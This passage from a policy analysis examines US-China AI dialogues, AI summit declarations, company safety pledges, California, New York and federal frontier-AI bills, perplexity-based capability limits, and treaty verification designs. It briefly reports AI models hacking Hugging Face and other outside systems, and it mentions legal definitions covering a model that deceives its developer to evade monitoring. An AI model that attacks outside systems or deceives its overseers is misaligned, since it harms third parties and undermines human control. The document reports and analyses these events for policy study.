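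The American record largely matches the Chinese list. According to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), the White House also announced the dialogue and the November exchange. It added that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) also reports this agreement. The Chinese list does not include a new name, and Xinhua was still writing "artificial intelligence" in November.

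The United States and China gave different accounts of their May summit in Beijing. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two records and found a "mutually useful ambiguity": Washington promoted deals, while Beijing emphasized a doctrine. Such ambiguity makes a summit easier to hold but a later agreement harder to build, because the two sides may disagree about what they have already accepted.

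American and Chinese officials held the first exchange during trade talks in New York in the week of the Washington summit. China's commerce ministry described it as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials from the two countries had already met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks, but Biden left office without a second round. That earlier dialogue lapsed, which is a reason to doubt that the 2026 one will last.

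The dialogue's place in the trade talks is another reason for doubt. Bessent leads for the United States, and his Chinese counterpart, Vice Premier He Lifeng, also handles trade. The dialogue gets attention from senior officials while trade relations are good, but a dispute over tariffs could end it. The current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two countries to use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Testing before release is the only item in any of these understandings that concerns the development of AI rather than its use. Comparing test methods does not oblige either country to hold back a model that fails, but a rule about dangerous models would need tests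 that both countries trusted.

The incident channel is less developed than the announcements suggest. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that neither government has said publicly who will staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. In summer 2026, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. It is unclear whether the United States would have to tell China about any similar attack, or only about one in which the models reached a Chinese network.

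It is also unclear whether the exchange planned for November took place. On 17 November, EconoTimes still described it as due. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, and the presidents discussed AI there two days later, so either government could count that conversation as the exchange. But the presidents met for only an hour and also discussed trade and Taiwan, so their conversation could not have replaced a working session on testing methods.

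### More signatures and fewer commitments

Larger groups of countries have been discussing AI since 2023, when Britain hosted an AI summit at Bletchley Park, the first in a series. More countries have since joined, but the summit texts have become less specific about dangerous systems.

| Summit | Endorsed by | US | China | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | The most capable AI could cause "catastrophic" harm, and countries should cooperate on the risk |
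| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Work towards shared thresholds for severe risks |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries | No | Yes | Inclusive and sustainable AI |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | About 90 countries and organisations | Yes | Yes | Wider access to AI and voluntary cooperation |

None of these texts is legally binding or provides for inspections. The Seoul ministers came closest to limiting frontier models when they agreed to work on identifying the point at which a model's capabilities would pose a severe risk without safeguards. They wanted proposals in time for the Paris summit, but the Paris statement contained no thresholds. A later summit could resume this work, but the series has moved away from it, and its name has changed from "AI Safety Summit" to "AI Action Summit" and then "AI Impact Summit".

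A separate series of meetings on military AI has lost support. The United States and China both endorsed a call for responsible military use at The Hague in 2023, but China did not endorse the text from the next meeting, in Seoul in 2024. At the third, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed, and the United States and China did not. Nine months later, Trump and Xi reached their understanding in Shenzhen. The two governments may find it easier to make a vague promise to each other than to accept a list of principles that dozens of other countries helped write.

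The Council of Europe's convention on AI is the only treaty among these agreements. The United States signed it in September 2024, under Biden. It needs five ratifications, including three from Council members, to take effect. Its exceptions exclude most of what a limit on frontier AI would cover.

In August 2025, the United Nations created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. They are a little like the Montreal Protocol's panels and yearly meetings, but the dialogue cannot set rules. The panel's mandate excludes military uses of AI and bars it from prescribing policy. When the General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, the United States was one of two countries to vote against.

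In July, China launched its own group, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with 29 countries and no major Western democracies (Roytburg 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). China presents it to developing countries as a way to share AI that a few American companies would otherwise dominate. If more AI diplomacy moves into rival organisations, a limit that covers both the United States and China will be harder to negotiate in any of them.

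### Did the earlier steps lead to the later ones?

The case that narrow agreements lead to broader ones is strongest for the United States and China. Their talks began with one decision about one kind of weapon. By November 2026 they had expanded to military action in general, incident alerts and plans for testing new models. Some Chinese analysts also see lasting institutions beginning to form. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told ABC News that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management looked like an effort to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". An assessment published by Fudan University (2026) after the May summit called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising and credited the meeting with bringing AI into a more pragmatic strategic dialogue.

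But the Lima statement may not have caused the growth that followed it. Neither China's September list nor Xinhua's report on the Shenzhen meeting mentions the statement, and the 2026 negotiations took place under a different American president. The statement created no meetings or staff that later talks could use. It may have helped as a precedent, since Xi has kept using the language of human control, but that language was common by 2026. Roytburg notes that Xi's words in Washington closely echoed those of speakers at the UN Security Council the day before.

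The events of 2026 explain the incident channel better. The attack on Hugging Face gave both governments an obvious reason to want warnings. In September a researcher resigned from Anthropic over what he considered reckless risks, and the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the Security Council for shared rules. These events could have alarmed the two governments enough to create the channel even if Biden and Xi had never discussed nuclear weapons.

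Trump's statements at first seem to suggest that narrow agreements will not lead to broader limits. On 24 September, the morning he received Xi at the White House, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Justice Department. Two days earlier he had told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. China was less dismissive in public, but its records of the September and November summits include nothing about slowing development or limiting what models can do.

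However, Trump rejected new guardrails before the September and November understandings, so they can't have caused his refusal. He said he wanted to preserve the American lead, and didn't argue that an existing agreement with China had dealt with the problem. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, similarly told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but value AI as a means of competing, which makes it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

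The dispute over chips is probably a larger obstacle to broader limits than any of the narrow understandings. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department issued a rule requiring licences for specified exports of advanced computing equipment to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. The rule also limits large-scale use of overseas data centres by companies based in China. Because the United States is already restricting China's computing power without accepting a limit on its own, Chinese officials could easily see a joint cap on training compute as part of the same policy. Pakistan, a founding member of China's new organisation, told the Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology".

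In *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), George Chen, a partner at the consultancy The Asia Group, suggests that the United States and China might begin with something fairly easy, such as farm trade, which could build trust. He counts AI and chip controls among the contentious issues. On this view, farm deals might do as much for a future AI treaty as another statement about human control.

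Dario Amodei proposed a more direct sequence to the Security Council. Countries would start with small agreements that all of them could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways to verify one another's commitments, and then create a global alert system. The United States and China have instead agreed on an alert channel first and have announced no verification. The channel is still worth having because it could prevent an accident from being mistaken for an attack, but it will not let either government check that the other keeps its promises, which is the purpose of verification.

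So far the understandings seem to have barely changed the chance of a frontier limit. Their scope has grown, but the new commitments are loosely worded and nobody can check whether they are kept. They have not yet displaced a stronger proposal, since neither government had put one forward. That could change quickly, because OpenAI's proposals for capability limits and Anthropic's call for a "speed limit" came only after Shenzhen. Either government could now, for the first time, use the understanding to turn down a more ambitious proposal.

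### Events in 2027 that would tell the two hypotheses apart

Another summit or statement about human control would be weak evidence, because both hypotheses predict more of them. Suppose someone thinks the existing understandings are equally likely to lead to broader limits or to block them. If they expect a new statement in 2027 with 80% probability in either case, the statement would not change their view. Now suppose they put the chance of a jointly agreed test for dangerous capabilities that year at 15% if the understandings lead to broader limits and 5% if they block them. Such a test would raise their confidence that the understandings lead to broader limits from 50% to 75%, while a year without one would lower it only to 47%.

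A joint test would be good evidence partly because it would extend the talks from uses of AI to its development. It would be stronger evidence if the officials in the existing dialogue had written it. If a major accident frightened both governments into setting up new talks, any resulting test would be due mostly to the accident.

The dialogue could face its first test on 10 January, when the trade truce ends. If AI officials kept meeting after the truce lapsed, that would show the dialogue could survive without the trade talks that produced it. If they stopped, as they did after Geneva in 2024, the September agreement would look more like a by-product of good trade relations than a step towards anything larger.

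Written terms would also favour the ratchet. The two governments could publish a threshold for incident alerts, or China could confirm the promise about military decisions in its own words. In September their armed forces agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication, and including a section on AI would turn Bessent's television remarks into rules officers could apply. The UN dialogue in New York in 2027 offers a similar test, because the United States and China could use it to invite other nuclear powers to join them.

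The clearest sign that the understanding was blocking broader limits would be an official citing it as a reason to refuse them. For example, if the Senate debated a limit on training compute, the administration might reply that Trump and Xi had already settled the matter in Shenzhen. Opponents of the European carbon charge used CORSIA in the same way. The official might have opposed the limit anyway, so one such remark would not prove that the understanding had blocked it. The evidence would be stronger if legislators who had supported the limit changed their minds and gave the same reason.

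## Have voluntary pledges and narrow laws on AI led to stronger rules?

In July 2023, before any law required it, seven American AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, promised the White House that they would test new models for dangerous abilities before release, bring in outside testers, and guard the models against theft. They described the pledge as a stopgap until regulations covered the same subjects.

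Some of what AI developers had pledged voluntarily became binding for a while. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and to share the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. California and New York still use the 10²⁶ figure to decide which models their laws cover.

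At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies made a more demanding promise. Each would publish a safety framework, a document stating which abilities would make a model too dangerous and what safeguards the company would then apply. If the safeguards could not keep the risks below thresholds that the company itself had chosen, it would not develop or release the model.

Lawmakers then began to require what the companies had promised. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on regulating frontier models through published safety frameworks, even as the federal government was fighting the states' attempts to regulate those models.

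The European version is the strictest. The EU's AI Act puts duties on companies whose general-purpose models could cause large-scale harm, and a code of practice published in July 2025 gives them one way to show that they comply. A company that signs the code must decide in advance how much risk is acceptable and hold back any model that exceeds that level. Signing is optional, and Meta refused, but companies that don't sign must still meet the Act's duties. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover for breaching those duties.

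California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, require large developers to publish safety frameworks, follow them and report serious incidents. Neither law prohibits releasing a dangerous model.

| Promise | Where it became binding | Where it was lost or weakened |
|---|---|---|
| Test models before release (2023) | Biden's order, until 2025; the EU | Trump revoked the order; SB 53 makes companies describe their tests but sets none for them to pass |
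| Publish a safety framework (2024) | The EU and California; New York from 2027 | Companies still write most of the contents |
| Hold back a model that is too dangerous (2024) | The EU, at thresholds the company sets | New York took a similar rule out of its law; Anthropic narrowed its own pause promise |

### The promise to stop

Anthropic had made the best-known version of the last promise in September 2023, before the Seoul summit, when it said it would pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 it dropped that commitment and said it would delay development only if it believed both that it was leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, argued that stopping alone would help nobody while competitors continued.

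OpenAI had written a similar exception into its framework in April 2025. It reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. Under clauses like these, a release by one careless developer can lead several companies to loosen their own rules.

California's SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic made its change, but it did not prevent the change. The law lets a company rewrite its framework at any time, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

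Companies have still stopped work at times. OpenAI did so in September 2026, and Anthropic put off training its next model. Landymore reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. The companies gave something up by pausing, but they decided for themselves when to stop and for how long, and they could change their minds, as Anthropic did in February.

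### What California passed after the veto

California offers a rare chance to compare a strong AI bill that was vetoed with a narrower one that became law. State senator Scott Wiener wrote both. The legislature passed SB 1047, the stronger bill, in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. He signed SB 53, the narrower one, exactly a year after the veto.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
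|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million in training cost | Above 10²⁶ FLOP, with most duties on companies earning over $500 million a year |
| Releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Ability to shut the model down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
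| Largest fine for a first violation | 10% of the cost of the training compute, so at least $10 million | $1 million |

Newsom justified the veto with an argument about crowding out. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller models might prove just as dangerous. He then asked a group of academics for advice, and they recommended disclosure, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that bills in California, New York and Michigan moved away from liability and towards transparency, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047.

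Newsom had vetoed the stronger SB 1047 a year earlier, so SB 53 did not displace it. But SB 53 may well have displaced a stronger law in New York. In June 2025 the New York legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that forbade companies to release a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it only after legislators accepted changes that brought most of the text into line with California's. The changes removed the ban on release and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and added a new office to oversee developers.

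The industry was already lobbying against the RAISE Act, and Hochul might have weakened it even without SB 53 to copy. But SB 53 gave her a respectable model for the weaker version, and she could present the result as consistency between states. This is the clearest case so far of a narrow AI law limiting how strict another law became.

California's narrow AI law, SB 53, does not seem to have kept the state from seeking broader rules for long. In November 2026, just over a year after SB 53 was enacted, the state proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI laboratories, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Both measures resemble parts of SB 1047 that were missing from SB 53. Alarm over a report that AI had greatly sped up Anthropic's own development probably explains the proposals better than anything SB 53 had set up.

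### Whose words go into the law?

Critics have warned since 2023 that company frameworks would reduce the pressure on governments to regulate. In October of that year, Siméon Campos, who founded the French safety group SaferAI, argued that Anthropic's policy made weak risk management look adequate, which could mislead policymakers. But Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who favoured such policies, expected them to make regulation easier, since a government could start by requiring what some companies already did.

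Christiano was right about the text, since the "frontier AI framework" that SB 53 requires is recognisably the document that companies promised in Seoul. Making that promise a legal duty matters because a company that ignores its own framework can now face a penalty. The penalty is small, at most 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company subject to all of the law's duties.

But a law copied from company practice tends to have the same gaps. The companies had set their own thresholds, and in California they still do. The critics' fear also fits the model in which firms regulate themselves just enough that campaigning for a law isn't worthwhile.

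Companies can also offer legislators a weak text directly. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the draft much weaker than a bill already before the House, and argued that it might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model than under existing law. He feared the draft would use up a rare moment when Congress was willing to act. That moment had not passed by December, when members of Congress put forward stronger bills.

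### A federal floor and a federal ceiling

Under pre-emption, a higher level of government bars lower levels from setting their own, often stricter, rules. Suppose Congress required every large developer to report serious incidents within 15 days. If the law is a floor, New York can keep its 72-hour deadline, and developers elsewhere gain a new duty to report. If the law is a ceiling, the federal deadline replaces New York's, and California could not shorten its own deadline after a bad accident, because only Congress could make the requirement stricter.

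In 2025 Republicans in Congress made the first attempt to bar state AI regulation, proposing a ten-year moratorium with no federal safety rules in return. *The moratorium fight continues*, from the AI politics newsletter Transformer, describes how a Senate committee rewrote the proposal so that states wanting money from a federal broadband programme would have to comply. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. That December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

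In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft Great American AI Act that offered federal safety rules in exchange for a three-year bar on state ones, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). *US Federal*, from the law firm DLA Piper, explains that state rules on matters such as companion chatbots would have survived, while three state laws on frontier developers might not have.

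The federal draft was stricter than the state laws in some places and looser in others. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out that, unlike the state definitions, the draft's definition of a critical safety incident did not require anyone to have been harmed. But the draft left out cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring. California and New York had included those cases, and a federal ceiling might have stopped them from requiring developers to report them.

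Brendan Steinhauser, head of the Alliance for Secure AI, liked the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but opposed the trade. "A national AI standard should protect at least as much as it preempts," he said, according to ArcaMax. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but judged that its sweeping pre-emption would make it do more harm than good unless Congress fixed it. That seems right for a field moving so quickly that only about three years separate the first White House pledge from the draft.

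Obernolte and Trahan returned in July with the FRONTIER Act. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. The bar on state laws was narrower than before. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that praised the bill, it would have overridden new state laws on outside audits, incident reports and risk disclosure, while mostly leaving states in charge of how people deploy and use AI. If Congress had passed that version, it could have blocked the laboratory monitors California proposed in November, depending on whether courts treated monitoring as a kind of audit.

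Congress did not pass it. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor. In November, Trahan released a revised FRONTIER Act that made the federal rules a minimum. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill.

### Three bills and an accord

Two more bills followed in the first week of December. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares all three. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

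| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| Republican sponsors | None | None | One |
| Who evaluates models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government staff inside the companies |
| Rule for release | No binding federal safety standards | Approval needed first | Model must meet government standards |
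| Limits on the growth of capabilities | No | No | Yes, if the regulator sets them |
| Stronger state laws | Remain | Remain | Remain |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a frontier limit. It would let the regulator limit how fast companies' models gain capabilities, or what goes into developing them. The regulator could also require human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues read as a power to ban fully automated AI research. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt work almost at once, but most measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, they would apply from September 2028.

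Earlier, narrower measures helped to shape these proposals. The FRONTIER Act came out of the June draft, which borrowed heavily from state laws that drew on the companies' own frameworks. But this borrowing does not explain why legislators suddenly wanted stronger rules. Bullock dates the change in Washington to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. The models' attacks on outside systems that summer and the fear of AI improving itself added to the pressure for stronger rules.

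On 29 September, Trump announced a new pledge that could also have reduced the pressure for a law, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page document. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump called it "morally binding". The accord calls for four layers of controls and auditing, and refers vaguely to later laws or regulations. Dario Amodei signed it and said it was only "a start". Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, which may suggest he thought no law was necessary.

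So far Amodei's description has held up better. The White House has since given the signatories until 31 December to hire outside auditors, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds that the companies have January dates for control standards and board reviews. Campaigning has also continued. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, cover the accord alongside the launch of Team Human, a movement that demands an international agreement to slow AI down. Members of Congress proposed the two strongest bills about nine weeks after the signing.

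None of this shows what Trump will do if such a bill reaches him. Democrats take control of Congress in January, which improves the bills' chances, but the bills would still need his signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto. If he vetoed one and cited the accord, that would be good evidence that the pledge had become a substitute for legislation.

### Limits that the companies would set themselves

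On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on capability itself, with a company having to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. Constantin notes that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, and that the first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, Altman and Brockman's measure came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who had called for industry-wide limits the week before.

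Pachocki's measure is perplexity. A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next one. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and

perplexity = e^(loss)

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. Better models score lower, so a limit would forbid companies to go below a certain perplexity.

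One clear advantage of such a limit over a cap on training compute is that it would not weaken as developers learned to reach the same ability with less compute.

Limiting perplexity has serious drawbacks, though. Perplexity measures a model after its first stage of training, when it learns to predict text. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches the model to solve problems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's published scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Nearly all of the company's progress in that period came from the later stage of training. A limit set just beyond GPT-4's score in 2023 would therefore have allowed most of what followed.

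Scores from different companies are also hard to compare. Suppose two models predict a page equally well, with a total loss of 160, but one divides the page into 100 tokens and the other into 80. The first has a perplexity of about 5.0 and the second about 7.4. Measuring loss per character would fix this, but the companies would still have to agree on which text to use.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. He agreed that loss is an excellent research tool but objected to basing a limit on it, arguing that loss misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that such a limit would push them to do more reinforcement learning instead. That shift would be another case of substitution, like chemical companies' move to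 HFCs when the ozone treaty phased out CFCs.

The Montreal Protocol grew stronger through adjustments, so adjustable limits deserve more credit than Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on educational technology, gave them when he dismissed OpenAI's post as a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. But the protocol's parties mostly used adjustments to tighten the controls, whereas OpenAI's limits would mostly be loosened, so a great deal depends on who decides that the safeguards are good enough. In Pachocki's version, as Kaplan describes it, each laboratory could adopt the limits individually. A company would then be judging its own safeguards while its rivals caught up. Anthropic was in that position when it gave up its pause commitment.

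The proposal could still be a first step toward stronger rules. Two rival companies published figures that laboratories rarely share, and a regulator with the powers in the SAFE AI Act would need figures like these to set a bound. An industry limit could also start within weeks, well before most of that bill would apply. In September, OpenAI called for national and international standards in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*. But Altman has linked the perplexity discussion to the White House accord, under which the companies write the standards. The proposal would look much less like a substitute for law if OpenAI backed a bill that let someone outside the company refuse it permission to pass the next limit.

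## Would what a narrow AI deal builds be usable for frontier limits, and in time?

Three published drafts show fairly well what governments would need before they could enforce a frontier limit. The most detailed, by Scher and colleagues, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Miotti's earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), would set the same ban and regulate runs from 10²¹ FLOP. *International Agreements on AI Safety* recommends a conditional treaty, which would allow large runs unless auditors found the risk unacceptable. Together, the drafts call for ways to find chips and check training runs, agreed tests of what models can do, a body that can change the thresholds, and penalties.

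### What the drafts require

Inspectors first need to find the chips, because they can't inspect a data centre they don't know about. Scher and colleagues would give each country 120 days to locate every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips and move it into a declared building. The country would send a register of its chips to a new technical body, update it every 90 days, and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Under Miotti's draft, governments would report their own large concentrations of hardware. The conditional treaty would add outside evidence, such as customs records, payments and electricity use, and have cloud companies report how much computing their customers buy.

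Inspectors then have to see what the chips are doing. Scher and colleagues propose placing American and Chinese inspectors on site, with access to the code and data, before any run above 10²² FLOP. Either country's inspectors could refuse to allow the run. Clusters of up to 16 H100s would stay unmonitored because they are slow. At full speed, such a cluster would take about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and about two years to perform 10²⁴.

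The conditional treaty relies most on tests. Government AI safety institutes would evaluate each large model during its development, and a country would have to pause the work if the institutes judged the risk unacceptable. But slightly rewording a question can change a model's score, and in 2024 the UK's institute said evaluations could not yet certify a system as safe.

Miotti proposes that governments review the thresholds in Geneva at least once a year, while the conditional treaty leaves the thresholds to the safety institutes. Scher and colleagues would let the head of their proposed technical body change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it.

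Penalties are the weakest part. Scher and colleagues would start with sanctions, then let governments disrupt a project that continued. A country that left the agreement would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its chip clusters. They admit such terms may not hold, since North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. Miotti's draft sends suspected violations to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. It also leaves the enforcement agency to later negotiations "in good faith". Governments made the same promise about chemical weapons in 1972 and took two decades to keep it.

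### What five narrow deals would leave behind

The table shows what each of five possible narrow deals between the United States and China would contribute to a frontier limit. The two countries could promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear launches, set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, or agree on common standards for testing models. They could also require companies that make DNA to check each order for sequences from dangerous pathogens, or declare their large data centres to each other.

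| Narrow deal | Finding chips | Checking training runs | Testing capabilities | Changing thresholds | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge on nuclear command | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Incident channel | Nothing | A way to ask about a suspicious run | Examples of what to test for | Contacts, but no power to decide | Nothing |
| Screening of DNA orders | Nothing | Customer checks that cloud companies could copy | A little expertise on biological risks | Practice in updating a list of hazards | Practice in refusing customers |
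| Shared evaluation standards | Nothing | A test to apply during monitored runs | Most of what is needed | A technical committee, if the deal creates one | Nothing, unless a law relies on the tests |
| Declarations of data centres | Most of what is needed for large sites | A list of places to inspect | Nothing | Nothing | Evidence of a breach, if a declaration is false |

The nuclear pledge would build the least that frontier limits could use. It might make each government more willing to trust the other, but it would give neither a way to inspect the other's AI training. Even a version with inspections would teach inspectors to examine command centres and launch procedures, skills that are of little use in a data centre.

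Miotti's draft includes an incident channel in the form of a hotline, and Scher and colleagues suggest such a channel as an early step. Officials could use it to ask about an unusual training run, but they would have no way to check the answer. Reports of accidents could also change opinion at home. *International Agreements on AI Safety* warns that people may respond only to concrete harm, and recommends incident reporting partly for that reason.

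DNA screening would reduce one of the dangers that make people want a frontier limit, and that may be reason enough to do it. It would help with the limit itself mainly by providing experience in checking customers. Researchers have proposed that companies renting out computing power identify their customers and report suspicious ones, as banks do. DNA companies would similarly have to tell legitimate buyers from front companies, but the staff, records and equipment would all be different.

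Shared evaluation standards would be more directly useful. American and British institutes have already jointly tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so allies can do this. China would be harder to include. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues say in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), a paper from the London think tank Chatham House, that China cannot accept outside access to a model's confidential weights, the numbers that training produces. Two governments could still agree on the questions and run the tests separately, but each would then have to trust the other's results.

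The governments would also have to agree on what a test result means. A model that can't answer questions about making a pathogen is probably safe in that respect, but one that can answer them may still be unable to help a beginner in a laboratory. The researcher Luca Righetti has suggested tests that would settle this, such as a randomised trial of whether people without training could make a biological weapon with a model's help. Such a trial would be much slower and more expensive than asking the model a list of questions.

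Declarations of data centres come closest to what a compute cap needs. Arms control treaties have often begun with similar declarations. The 1922 Washington Naval Treaty included inventories of warships, and under the 1991 START treaty the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the locations and site diagrams of their strategic weapons. Barnett (2026) says in *The Closing Window* that slowing or steering AI development takes largely the same infrastructure as halting it. A register of data centres would therefore be useful even if governments later chose a much looser limit than the one Scher and colleagues want.

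A list of the largest sites would add less than it seems, because intelligence agencies probably know where most of them are. Serial numbers, notice of transfers and visits by inspectors would add more, because they could reveal chips that satellites miss. Barnett notes that governments may refuse to include military data centres, which would leave an obvious gap, and may stockpile chips if they expect a ban. Even a country that declared everything would still have to convince its rival that it had hidden nothing.

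None of the five deals would create a body with the power to tighten a threshold, or penalties strong enough to deter a large country. Creating either would require the United States and China to give up some control over their own AI industries, and practice on smaller matters doesn't make that concession much easier.

### Could the next agreement arrive in time?

Past treaties give a rough idea of how long the next step might take. The table shows how long governments took between steps in the ozone, nuclear test and chemical weapons cases, and when each interval would end if counted from the Shenzhen understanding in November 2026.

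| Steps | Time between them | Same interval from Shenzhen |
|---|---|---|
| London to Copenhagen controls on ozone-depleting chemicals | 2 years 5 months | Spring 2029 |
| Vienna Convention to Montreal Protocol | 2 years 6 months | Spring 2029 |
| Montreal Protocol to London controls | 2 years 9 months | Late summer 2029 |
| Proposal to limit HFCs to the Kigali Amendment | 7 years | Late 2033 |
| Partial test ban to a 150-kiloton limit on underground tests | 11 years | Late 2037 |
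| Biological to chemical weapons treaty | Nearly 21 years | 2047 |
| Partial to full nuclear test ban | 33 years | About 2060 |

These are the dates when governments adopted or signed the texts. The texts often took effect later, and the full test ban is still not in force.

Even the fastest of these steps would come too late under the shortest current forecasts. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote one such forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, for the AI Futures Project, the group behind the widely read scenario AI 2027. They expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down substantially. A company would then rather do its research with AI alone than with the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

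Their main evidence is an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR thinks Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It thinks AI causes about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues conclude that AI alone has sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Three months earlier, they had put the chance of such a speed-up by November at less than 4%, even in their most aggressive forecast.

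Lifland and colleagues then projected the trend in several ways. Simple extrapolations mostly put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. A more complex model gave February 2027 when they kept only the runs that matched the estimated speed-up. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the methods rely on figures about a single company. The team also warns that it published quickly and may have made errors.

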